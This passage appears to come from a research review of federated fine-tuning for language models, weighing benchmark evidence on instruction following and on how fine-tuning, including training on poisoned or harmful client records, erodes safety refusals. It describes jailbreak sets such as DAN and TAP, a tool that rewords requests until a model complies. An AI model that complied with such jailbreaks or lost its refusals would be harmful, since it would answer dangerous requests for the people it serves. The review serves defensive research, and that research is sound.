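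The score for clients training alone is an average over only two randomly chosen clients. In a supplementary test on Fed-WildChat, these two scored 3.54 and 4.09, and the joint model scored 4.69. The gap between the two clients (0.55) was almost as large as the gap between the better one and the joint model (0.60). Some of the other 98 clients might have scored higher alone than the joint model did, so the average gain does not rule out negative transfer. The benchmark also has no baseline trained on pooled data and no even split of the data across clients, so it cannot measure how much the mismatch hurt the joint model.

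### Grouping by language

Fed-Aya offers a more direct look at mismatch, because clients who write in different languages have an obvious reason to train apart. Ye, Ge and colleagues compared one federation of all clients with separate federations for each language. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10, with a human answer as reference:

| Language | One client alone | All clients together | Same language only |
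|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.55 | 2.50 | 3.30 |
| Chinese | 4.95 | 5.25 | 5.35 |
| English | 7.20 | 8.00 | 7.65 |
| French | 4.20 | 5.35 | 6.45 |
| Portuguese | 3.85 | 4.95 | 4.10 |
| Russian | 4.50 | 5.65 | 4.80 |
| Spanish | 5.55 | 5.50 | 5.90 |
| Mean | 4.69 | 5.31 | 5.36 |

Grouping raised the French score from 5.35 to 6.45 and lowered the English score from 8.00 to 7.65, but made almost no difference to the average across the seven languages. The groups had fewer examples than the full federation, so the similar average suggests that each example is more useful when it is in the right language.

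The results for single languages are too noisy to guide a decision. All but one of the published language scores are multiples of 0.05, which suggests that GPT-4 rated only 20 answers per language. One answer that got a 10 instead of a 1 would then move a score by 0.45, more than the drop in English. The local baselines look just as noisy, since a client with only Chinese data scored 8.10 in English, higher than the English client's 7.20.

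Clients' tasks are harder to tell apart than their languages. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Federated Fine-Tuning for MoE-based Large Language Models*, infer them from inside the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Clients report how often they use each expert, which experts they use together and how decisive the router is. The server groups clients with similar patterns, averages within each group and then combines the groups into one model, with weights

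$$w_q \propto \exp\!\big(-\tau\,\lVert z_q - z_{\text{center}}\rVert^2\big)$$

where $z_q$ is the group's position in the space of tasks, $z_{\text{center}}$ is the average position of all clients, and $\tau$ sets how quickly weight falls with distance. The size of a group does not enter the formula directly. A lone hospital among seven banks could therefore count for more than an eighth of the average or for almost nothing, depending on $\tau$.

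### Preference training on 747 users

Ye, Ge and colleagues used DPO for Fed-ChatbotPA, starting from Alpaca-7B, a model with instruction tuning but no preference training. Besides MT-Bench, they used Vicuna, another set of open-ended questions for which a judge model rates the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | MT-Bench, first turn | Vicuna | AdvBench refusals | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.96 | 6.31 | 9.4% | 40.4% |
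| One client alone | 4.12 | 6.62 | 11.0% | 38.3% |
| FedAvg | 4.44 | 7.06 | 16.2% | 39.7% |
| FedAdagrad | 4.40 | 6.79 | 11.0% | 40.3% |

The joint model followed instructions better and refused more harmful requests than the starting model, and it lost less general knowledge than a client training alone. On AdvBench's 520 requests, the refusal rate rose from 9.4% to 16.2%, or about 35 more refusals, which is too many to attribute to chance. But the joint model still answered about five out of six harmful requests. Because the starting model refused so few, the test cannot show whether a well-protected model would keep its refusals when clients' preferences differ.

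The averaging rules also fall into two groups. Models trained with FedAdagrad, FedYogi and FedAdam, which rescale the server's updates using past ones, refused 11.0% to 11.8% of the requests and stayed within 0.2 points of their starting MMLU score. Models trained with FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedAvgM refused 13.3% to 16.2% and lost 0.5 to 0.9 points. This is probably because the three rescaling rules, with the settings used, changed the model less. If so, the differences in refusals are weak evidence of which rule handles mismatched preferences best.

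### Why drift corrections add little

SCAFFOLD and FedProx seldom beat FedAvg on these data, although they should help most when clients differ. In the multi-turn test on Fed-WildChat, FedAvg scored 3.99, SCAFFOLD 3.79 and FedProx 3.75. Ye, Ge and colleagues offer two reasons: a pretrained model already handles heterogeneous data better, and clients that train only small LoRA matrices for about ten steps have little opportunity to overfit their own data.

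Both reasons fit the theory of drift, in which shorter movements and fewer local steps leave less to correct. But the researchers didn't test them separately, which would take runs with different numbers of local steps, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, on the same clients. An institution that makes a full pass over its records every round may take far more than ten steps, in which case the second reason would no longer apply.

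SCAFFOLD was also at a disadvantage because clients participated so rarely. It relies on each client's estimate of its own recent gradient, but with 3 of 50 clients per round for 50 rounds, the average client took part only three times, so most estimates were missing or many rounds old. On Fed-Aya, where the average client took part about 21 times, SCAFFOLD had the highest mean score of all the methods, 4.97 against 4.90 for FedAvg. That lead is too small to prove that frequent participation helps SCAFFOLD, but a consortium of a few hospitals that join every round would avoid the problem and test the method more fairly.

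In the published version of the benchmark, Ye, Ge and colleagues added a run that kept the small contributors and another that used Mistral-7B, a stronger model. FedAdam had the best average score in both, with 6.32 against 6.15 for FedAvg in the first and 7.55 against 7.40 in the second. However, FedAdam changes how the server applies the averaged update and does not correct drift on the clients. SCAFFOLD, which does correct drift, scored slightly below FedAvg in both runs, so the results are consistent with the claim that drift corrections add little.

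### Tests with IFEval

Programs that check instructions directly would give firmer evidence than a judge's ratings. Abourayya, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Aggregation*, report IFEval scores for a method called FedCoFiT, in which clients exchange answers instead of parameters:

1. Each client trains on its own data and answers the same 500 public prompts.
2. The server turns the answers into embeddings and groups those with similar meanings.
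3. For each prompt, the server picks the answer nearest the center of the largest group.
4. Clients add these prompts and answers to their training data.

The table compares FedCoFiT with pooled training, FedIT (which averages the LoRA factors separately) and FLoRA (which stacks them to avoid the averaging error).

| Model and training data | Pooled | FedIT | FLoRA | FedCoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
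| TinyLlama, Dolly | 49.3 | 43.8 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, Dolly | 54.2 | 50.4 | 53.3 | 54.4 |
| LLaMA2-13B, Dolly | 58.7 | 52.4 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| TinyLlama, Alpaca | 52.0 | 49.2 | 51.1 | 50.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, Alpaca | 55.2 | 50.9 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| LLaMA2-13B, Alpaca | 59.2 | 53.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 |

FedIT scored lower than pooled training in all six comparisons, by 4.8 points on average, while the other two methods matched pooled training. With about 500 prompts, each score has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the ranking of the top methods is unreliable, but FedIT's consistent shortfall is hard to attribute to chance. It suggests that the way the server averages LoRA matrices can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions.

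In each run, the researchers divide a single dataset among the clients, and they describe no deliberate skew, so as far as the design shows, mismatch is not the cause. They also do not report the starting models' scores or specify which of IFEval's four scores they use.

Mismatched clients could pose a particular problem for FedCoFiT, because the most common answer becomes training data for all clients, even if the one client with relevant expertise disagrees. The source of the public prompts also matters. With TinyLlama and Dolly, taking them from chat conversations instead of Dolly lowered the IFEval score to 46.9.

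### A controlled mismatch in language

Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *Optimizing Multilingual LLMs via Federated Learning*, did vary the mismatch, though without IFEval. Eight clients fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on translations of the same general instruction set into eight languages. At one extreme each client had a single language. At the other, its main language made up 15% of its data and each of the other seven about 12%, which is almost an even split. Every client always had 48,960 training examples. The score is ROUGE-L, averaged over the languages:

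| Training | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.167 |
| Federated, one language per client | 0.203 |
| Federated, half of each client's data in one language | 0.217 |
| Federated, nearly even split | 0.221 |
| Pooled | 0.237 |

This is nearly the full set of comparisons needed to isolate the effect of heterogeneity. The gap between pooled training and the most uneven federation is 0.034. It shrinks to 0.016 when the split is nearly even, so 0.018 of it appears only with the mismatch. The even split helped most in Serbian, Croatian and Basque, the languages in which the model had seen the least text during pretraining.

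Negative transfer also occurred in every language. The clients' own models averaged 0.232 on their own languages, while the joint model of single-language clients averaged 0.203. The languages were compatible, since the pooled model beat the clients' own models in seven of the eight.

Differences in training length complicate the result. Clients stopped when their own validation loss no longer improved. The single-language federation stopped after 11,200 steps, fewer than any client took alone, while the nearly even one ran for 75,700. Sant and colleagues attribute the early stop to drift, which would make the shorter training part of the harm. But they also let lone clients go longer without improvement before stopping, so some of the negative transfer may come from the stopping rule. Comparing runs of equal length would settle whether it does.

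*FLEx* (2025) uses ROUGE-L to measure how well models follow instructions when each client has one type of task, such as classification or summarization. ROUGE-L is a limited measure of instruction following because it scores overlap with a reference answer. A good answer in different words can score poorly. If a user asks for a summary without patients' names, a summary that includes one name breaks the instruction but can still overlap almost perfectly with the reference.

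### What a judge's score measures

The alternatives also have weaknesses. Wu and colleagues list five tools for evaluating the quality of instruction following, including MT-Bench and Vicuna, and all five rely on people's or models' judgments. In *FedLLM-Bench*, the prompt GPT-4 uses to rate answers against a reference has four criteria: the answer should be in the right language, do what the instruction asks, make sense and be fluent. Only the second is about compliance, so a model could score higher by writing better French without following instructions any better.

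Answer length may also distort the scores. Judge models can be biased toward long answers, and most users in Fed-ChatbotPA preferred the longer of two responses. DPO on their choices could therefore raise a score partly by making answers longer.

The same models ranked differently on MT-Bench and Vicuna, which is the clearest sign that these scores are unreliable. On Fed-ChatbotIT, SCAFFOLD, FedAdam and FedAdagrad had the lowest first-turn MT-Bench scores of the seven federated methods but the highest Vicuna scores. FedAvg came second on MT-Bench and last on Vicuna. When the gaps are a few tenths of a point, such scores are therefore nearly useless for ranking averaging rules. The advantage of federated training over training alone is more credible, because it appeared on both tests, with every method and both Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

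An institution can get a more useful measure by writing checks for its own instructions. A hospital could test whether a discharge summary stays under 200 words, lists every prescribed drug and leaves out the patient's name. It could run the same few hundred prompts on the starting model, its own model and the joint model without sharing the prompts.

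## Single-institution experiments: how ordinary fine-tuning changes behaviour

In every round of federated training, each client fine-tunes the model before averaging, just as an institution working alone would. If this fine-tuning makes a model answer harmful requests, the averaged model includes that damage even when the clients' data match perfectly. Experiments with a single trainer measure the effects of this fine-tuning and test explanations for them.

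### How far refusals fall

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on two collections of everyday instructions, Dolly and Alpaca. They used 14,624 examples from versions of each collection without safety-related questions. They trained each model on each dataset for five passes and repeated each run with five random seeds. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that the model fulfils, according to a judge model.

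The score rose substantially in all four combinations, and further passes either raised it more or left it unchanged. The size of the rise depends heavily on chance. After four passes over Dolly, Llama scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. The same finished model also scored differently from one test to the next when it sampled its answers at random. Researchers who train each model only once could therefore judge one method safer than another when the difference came from the seed.

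The starting point is uncertain too. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but they link to the plain pretrained versions, which would have had few trained refusals to lose. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, give a clearer before-and-after comparison. They started from chat models with safety training and trained them for three passes over 10,000 examples. The table shows the attack success rate on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests, in percent:

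| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8 | 23.8 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0 | 61.8 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5 | 61.8 | 78.5 |

The last Qwen figure may be unreliable, because the same three test scores also appear among the Llama-3 results under a different method. The other rows show very large losses. The starting model also matters, since the same Alpaca training did much less damage to Llama-3 than to Llama-3.1.

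*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, reports a counterexample in which one pass of ordinary LoRA training over 5,000 Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.2-3B's refusals from 82 to 95 out of 100 harmful requests. Qwen3-4B's refusals fell from 100 to 99. The 13-request rise is too large to be explained by the choice of requests alone. But the survey identifies refusals by keywords in a neighbouring experiment, and if it also did so here, part of the rise could come from refusals being worded more conventionally.

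The amount of training probably explains some of the disagreement. The models in the table were trained on 30,000 examples, counting repeats, six times as many as those of Li and colleagues. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used only 1,000 random Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1's attack success rate on DirectHarm4 rose to 26.3%, compared with 61.8% with the larger set. Its rate on another test, HEx-PHI, fell from 7.9% to 5.2%. Llama-3 doesn't fit this pattern, since its rate on DirectHarm4 was higher after 1,000 examples (36.8%) than after 10,000 (23.8%).

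Fraser and colleagues also ran a control to separate the effect of the data from that of the training method. They kept the questions, replaced the answers with ones Llama had written itself, and fine-tuned it again. Harmfulness ended slightly above its starting level and far below where it ended after training on the original answers. LoRA and compressed weights are therefore not enough to remove refusals unless the training answers also differ from what the model would have written. The control is a weak test of the training method, because training a model on its own answers should change it little in any case. Still, the result suggests that FedSDR's rewriting step, which restates clients' answers in the model's own style, might help preserve refusals, although Ren and colleagues did not test this.

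GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, became less harmful after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after training. A consortium that trains an open model on its own machines would not benefit from any such safeguards.

### Recognising harm but complying

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues looked for the change inside Llama-3-8B. At each layer, a model turns text into a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers computed two directions from these. The first runs from the activations for harmful prompts to those for harmless ones. The second runs from responses that refuse a harmful request to responses that comply with it:

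$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h(x_i, y_i^{\text{comply}}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h(x_i, y_i^{\text{refuse}})$$

where $h$ is the average activation over a response. In the middle layers the two directions were nearly at right angles, so a model can move along one and hardly move along the other. Fine-tuning on harmless data had roughly that effect. The activations for harmful requests moved far toward compliance and only slightly toward "harmless". Harmful and harmless prompts also stayed in separate clusters. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harm but has become more compliant in general.

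*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. It finds that benign training leaves the internal representation of safety intact and mostly damages the late layers that turn this representation into a refusal.

The separate clusters may reflect differences in topic or phrasing rather than harmfulness, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this problem in its own similar test, in which a simple classifier told the two kinds of prompt apart with 99.7% accuracy. Such a result shows that the information needed to distinguish the prompts is available somewhere in the model, but not that this information affects whether the model refuses.

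A filtering experiment gives the compliance account some indirect support. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues scored each training example by how strongly it pushed the model toward compliance and removed the top fifth. Llama-3.1's attack success rate after training fell from 61.8% to 32.5% on Alpaca and from 80.5% to 47.0% on Dolly. An older filter that removed the same share of the data only reduced the rates to 58.3% and 78.8%, so the improvement did not come from having less data. Even with the better filter, the rates were three to four times as high as before training. This fits the argument in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that a few conflicting examples are sufficient but not necessary to cause the damage, which means a hospital can't count on cleaning its records to solve the problem.

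### From restraint to answering

Some examples may do more damage than others because they train the model to answer where it would have refused. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the starting model's response to a training prompt with the training answer. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless questions, and training on a normal answer to such a question moves the model from restraint toward answering. Wang and colleagues argue that this shift can carry over to harmful requests. A hospital could easily have training examples of this kind, since its staff ask legitimate questions about overdoses and poisons.

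Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on harmless examples increased its harmfulness more when the model had initially refused many of them. On AdvBench, where a judge rated the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5, the model scored 1.01 before training and 1.13 after 300 steps on ordinary Alpaca examples, which it had little tendency to refuse. It scored 2.82 after the same number of steps on harmless examples of which it had initially refused 34%. A content filter flagged none of these examples as harmful.

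The most careful comparison used four versions of the same 100 questions, always with the same answers. The starting model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts, and the harmfulness scores after training were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. This was a single run, so the exact gaps may not be reliable, but harmfulness rose with the initial refusal rate, as the account predicts. Initial refusals don't fully explain the results, though. The model had refused 94% and 91% of the prompts in two other datasets, yet training on them led to attack success rates of 5% and 69%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model can fit the answers using some superficial feature of the prompts. If it can, its general tendency to refuse stays intact.

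If the move toward answering causes the damage, training on the same prompts with refusals as the answers should do no damage. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 prompts and two sets of refusals. When every answer was the same refusal, the attack success rate was zero, but the model also refused all 200 harmless instructions in a separate test. With 154 different refusals, the attack success rate was again zero, and the model refused 66.5% of the harmless instructions, up from 3.0% before training. The control can't confirm the explanation because the model refused so many harmless instructions too. The refusals were also much less varied than the 1,000 ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues call the result unresolved.

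The model trained on ordinary answers to the same prompts refused 3.5% of the harmless instructions, almost the same as before. Staff who used it for everyday work would notice no difference in its willingness to help, even though 94% of its answers to harmful requests now contained no refusal phrase. The average harmfulness was 2.82, so not all of those answers were dangerous.

### Refusals as easily overwritten outliers

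Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues study the refusals instead of the new data. They describe a stock refusal as an outlier because it differs from the model's usual way of writing and hardly depends on the request. They gave two chat models 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions and compared the first five words of the answers. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of answers to the harmless instructions and more than 20% of answers to the harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B's answers to harmful instructions began the same way.

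Two further tests suggest that a model learns a stock refusal much as it would learn any fixed sentence. The model took about 100 steps to learn either a fixed refusal or an unrelated fixed sentence. The two also produced similarly large gradients for the output layer's parameters, 58.6 and 54.4, while a response that explained what was wrong with the particular request produced a gradient of only 7.3.

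The researchers then trained pretrained models on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful requests, paired either with fixed refusals or with such "natural" responses. Afterwards they trained each model on 10,000 harmless Alpaca examples. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench responses that a judge rated 3 or higher for harmfulness:

| Model | Fixed refusals: before and after | Natural responses: before and after |
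|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

Natural responses produced the safer model at every stage, but they did not always preserve safety better than fixed refusals. With Qwen, the harmful share rose by 29.9 points after natural responses and by 25.6 after fixed refusals. With Mistral, the increases were nearly equal. Natural responses clearly preserved safety better only with Llama, where the harmful share rose by 25.5 points, compared with 38.0 after fixed refusals.

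A test with mathematics data supports the outlier account better, although it also used Llama. Three passes over 7,473 school-level problems reduced refusals from 60.6% to 16.2% in the model trained with fixed refusals, which kept about a quarter of them, and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the model trained with natural responses, which kept about half. The natural responses were also longer, more varied and more specific to the request, and Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues say they have not fully separated these causes. Before the mathematics training, the two models refused similar shares of safe requests on XSTest (9.2% and 9.6%), so the natural responses had not simply made the model more cautious.

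The mathematics result is hard to explain with Wang and colleagues' account, because models don't normally refuse arithmetic, so training on it has no restraint to remove. They found that 1,000 mathematics problems did almost no harm to a Llama chat model, which had an attack success rate of 3% afterwards. The two studies differ in the amount of mathematics used for training, but probably also in how firmly the refusals were established beforehand. Meta had trained the chat model extensively for safety, while Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues had taught a pretrained model to refuse with 1,000 examples. If a consortium adds its own refusals to an open model, ordinary training may therefore remove them sooner than the developer's.

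The accounts are otherwise compatible. The model could shift internally toward compliance, training on wrongly refused questions could be one cause of that shift, and stock refusals could offer little resistance to it.

### Keeping updates away from safety

If refusals depended on a few directions among the model's parameters, an institution could train only in the others. SaLoRA works on this principle and keeps LoRA's changes at right angles to directions that it identifies as critical for safety. Li and colleagues report refusal rates for it on the same 100 requests:

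| Model and training data | Before | Ordinary LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmless data | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B, harmless data | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 5% harmful pairs | 82% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B, 5% harmful pairs | 100% | 6% | 12% |

Li and colleagues conclude that SaLoRA preserves safety well under benign training, but ordinary LoRA did no damage in that test, so there was nothing for SaLoRA to prevent. Its lead on Llama was four requests. The experiment is much more informative about the effect of the data's contents. Replacing 250 of the 5,000 examples with harmful ones cut Llama's refusal rate under ordinary LoRA from 95% to 4%. SaLoRA preserved only a few more refusals than ordinary LoRA when trained on the same mixture.

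Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety depends on a separate set of directions in parameter space, using five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each model's parameters before safety training from those after it and took the strongest directions of the difference as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics data containing 20% harmful examples and filtered the resulting parameter changes by direction. Filtering reduced usefulness and harmfulness together. For example, unfiltered training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. With half of the directions filtered out, accuracy was 75%. Harmfulness was 1.60 when the researchers chose the directions from the safety training and 1.48 when they chose them at random, so the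 candidate safety directions were no better than random ones for limiting harmfulness.

The main directions of the updates from useful and harmful training overlapped more than those from safety and harmful training. A dedicated safety subspace would produce the opposite result.

Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar overlap between activations for harmful and useful prompts, which can be true even if the two kinds of prompt form separate clusters, as in DataShield. For example, if harmful prompts lie at −1 on a line and harmless ones at +1, the two groups share a direction, but a boundary at 0 separates them. The overlap is good evidence against filtering out whole directions, but a model could still distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

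Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, accept that safety depends on a few sensitive directions and argue that training drifts into them anyway. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the parameters, they approximate the damage to safe behavior as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how sharply that behavior changes in each direction. If only 100 of a billion directions were sensitive, a random change would put about a ten-millionth of its squared length into them, which would be harmless. But training doesn't move at random, and its direction changes along the way.

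A two-parameter model shows how training can damage refusals even if its first steps do not affect them. Suppose training minimizes $-x - xy$ from the point (0, 0), and the damage to refusals is $4y^2$. At the start, the slope is zero in the $y$ direction, so training changes only $x$. As $x$ grows, increasing $y$ starts to lower the loss too. After a short time $t$, $y$ is about $t^2/2$ and the damage is about $t^4$, so doubling the training time makes the damage about sixteen times as large. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result for early training, provided the training loss has the kind of curvature that links $x$ and $y$ here.

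The theory is a weaker objection to SaLoRA than it first appears. In the example, a rule that kept $y$ at zero throughout training would prevent the damage. The objection holds only if the sensitive directions turn as the model changes, so that a fixed rule ends up protecting the wrong ones. Springer and colleagues argue that this happens, but in their proof the turning is only a minor correction near the starting point.

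Springer and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B confirm that a few directions dominate $F$. They did not measure the curvature condition because it takes too much computation. A simpler score, which measures how much an update overlaps with the sensitive directions, separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones under full fine-tuning. With LoRA, which most federated projects use, the score did not clearly predict harm. They also report that every dataset made the models more harmful, while Li and colleagues saw refusals rise in the same Llama model after benign training. The theory can explain why harmless data sometimes weaken refusals, but institutions can't yet use it to predict whether their own data will.

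### Instruction following

There is much less evidence on instruction following. The 4.8-point loss that *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* reports after medical training is an average over IFEval and two other tests, so it doesn't measure the decline in instruction following alone.

The paper traces the loss to tokens where the model is confident and the training answer differs. If the model gives one word a probability of 95% and the record contains another, the training loss is large and so is the change to the parameters. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning gives such tokens less weight and concentrates on those where the model is unsure. This fits the control by Fraser and colleagues, in which a model trained on its own answers changed little. It could also apply to refusals, since training a model to answer a question it confidently refuses creates the same kind of conflict. In principle, the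 method has a drawback for a hospital, because it also gives less weight to records that correct the model's confident mistakes.

### From one copy to an average

These experiments make it likely that some clients' copies will refuse less often after local training, even if the clients' records contain nothing harmful. The effect of averaging depends on whether the copies change in the same direction. For example, the hospital, the bank and the software firm might have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If local training moves all three copies three units toward compliance, their average also moves three units, but if only the software firm's copy moves by that much, the average moves 0.3 units.

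Mismatched data could thus dilute the damage, but clients with different records could still add to it if training on instructions of any kind makes a model more compliant. Even a small average shift may matter if refusals fail once the shift passes a threshold, and shifts could add up over many rounds. The server would have trouble filtering out harmful shifts, given how much useful and harmful updates overlapped in the tests by Ponkshe and colleagues. But none of these researchers averaged separately trained copies, so their results can't show which effect is stronger.

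## Federated experiments on refusing harmful requests

Averaging can dilute a loss of refusals or spread it to every client, depending on both what the clients' records contain and how the records are split. All the clients may hold examples of refusals, some may unknowingly hold harmful answers, or a few may hold only harmful answers.

### Refusals in every client's data

OpenFedLLM, a 2024 framework that several later studies build on, was used in one of the earliest tests. Five clients held random shares of HH-RLHF, a public collection of 161,000 human judgments about which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful. They used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter "uncensored" assistant, which had no safety training and so had few refusals that fine-tuning could remove. The HHH column shows how often the model chose the less harmful of two answers.

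| Model | AdvBench refusals | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.6% | 67.2% | 4.05 |
| One client alone | 31.4% | 74.1% | 4.10 |
| FedAvg | 39.0% | 75.9% | 4.20 |
| SCAFFOLD | 44.8% | 75.9% | 4.22 |
| FedProx | 19.2% | 72.4% | 4.12 |

The FedAvg model refused 40 more of AdvBench's 520 requests than the lone client's model did. Its lead on HHH is too small to confirm this gain, because all HHH scores are multiples of 1/58 and the lead is 1/58, or one question.

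FedProx did much worse, and its model refused 63 fewer requests than the lone client's. This is probably because its penalty on moving away from the current model also slows learning to refuse. Its MT-Bench score was as good as the lone client's, so a consortium that chose its averaging rule by MT-Bench would not have noticed the difference in refusals. The scores were measured after 1,000 training steps, and FedProx might have caught up later.

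The clients had random shares of the same data, so there was little mismatch for SCAFFOLD to correct. Its lead over FedAvg, about 30 requests, is therefore not evidence that correcting client drift protects refusals. The starting model also refused too few harmful requests for the test to show whether fine-tuning preserves existing refusals. The FedLLM-Bench experiment with real users' preferences had the same limitation.

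Very little safety data may be enough to teach refusals. In the attack-free baseline of *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), using safety data for 3% of each client's 500 examples raised the joint model's safety score from 38.5 to 95, while its MT-Bench score barely changed (4.24 and 4.23).

### Harmful answers spread evenly

Harmful records can weaken refusals even without any mismatch between clients. In *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI* (Noh and Baek, 2025), 20 clients each had 1,000 examples, 30% of which were harmful answers. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, responded safely to 99.6% of AdvBench requests. After federated training, this fell to 72.5% with FedAvg and 72.7% with SCAFFOLD, which had no real mismatch to correct.

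The model also became a much worse assistant, with its MT-Bench score falling from 6.8 to 2.7 under FedAvg. The training set consisted of sensitive questions, and the lack of ordinary instructions may have done as much damage as the harmful answers. The study didn't include a run on the acceptable answers alone, which would have separated the two causes.

It does include a partial substitute, in which each client filters its records before training with Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. As downloaded, the filter caught only 0.5% of the harmful answers. After further training on labeled examples from the same collection, it caught 73.7%, but only 56.7% of the answers it removed were harmful. These rates imply that filtering reduced the harmful share of the data from 30% to about 13%. Safe responses on AdvBench rose only from 72.5% to 81.2%. Removing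 most of the harmful answers recovered about a third of the loss in safety, either because the remaining ones were enough to do damage or because some of the loss came from fine-tuning on this kind of data, whether or not the answers were harmful.

### Accuracy and refusals side by side

In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured general knowledge and safety after training on harmful records that clients did not know they held. Ten clients trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on about 16,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 40% were harmful and had a harmful answer as the preferred response. DAN is a set of 1,405 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a request in a role-play or a long story, and TAP is a program that keeps rewording a request until the model complies. All figures are percentages.

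| Test | Starting model | Harmful data included | FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, attack success | 10.8 | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| TAP, attack success | 67.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 |
| DAN, attack success | 83.6 | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts answered | 24.0 | 44.0 | 25.0 |
| XSTest, safe prompts refused | 7.2 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 59.6 | 57.9 | 59.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.9 | 33.9 | 38.9 |

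Attack success on AdvBench almost tripled, while the MMLU score fell by only 1.7 points. An institution that tested general knowledge alone would have seen a slightly weaker model and missed that it answered about 100 more harmful requests.

On DAN, by contrast, the model answered about 70 fewer jailbreak prompts after training on the harmful data, a drop too large to attribute to chance in the choice of prompts. The starting model already answered most of them, so the rate could not have risen much, but this doesn't explain why it fell. Zhu and colleagues offer no explanation. The evidence for a loss of safety is still convincing because the other three tests all show one, but a consortium that had used only DAN would have concluded that the harmful records made its model safer.

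Zhu and colleagues also trained on the harmless pairs alone, and attack success on AdvBench then ended at roughly FedDetox's level. Most of the rise to 30.8% must therefore come from the harmful records, not from preference training or federation. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, follow the same pattern, at 45.8% after training on harmless pairs and 33.9% with the harmful ones. In mathematics, however, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.7% to 56.8% after harmless training and to 53.5% with the harmful data, so more than half of that loss was not due to harmful content.

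These results don't isolate the effect of mismatch between clients' data. Zhu and colleagues changed the content of the data between runs but not how it was split among the clients, and they don't say how they split it.

In FedDetox, each client runs a small classifier with 25 million parameters, trained to imitate Llama Guard 3. If the classifier flags a prompt as unsafe, the client makes a standard refusal the preferred response and the original harmful answer the rejected one. This lowered attack success on AdvBench to 14.0%, compared with 25.6% from discarding the flagged examples.

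Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model needs explicit refusals because removing harmful examples leaves a "knowledge void". But the run on harmless pairs had the same void and ended near 14%. If the classifier had caught every harmful example, discarding them should have given a similar result. The gap more likely arose because some harmful examples got past the classifier and the added refusals offset them.

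The repair is also incomplete, since TruthfulQA scores recovered only 5.0 of the 11.9 points lost to harmful content. Because the classifier checks the prompt and not the answer, it could turn a nurse's legitimate question about an overdose into a training example of refusal. XSTest results show no sign of this, since the model trained with FedDetox refused fewer safe prompts than the starting model, but a hospital would need to repeat the test with its own questions.

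### A few clients with only harmful answers

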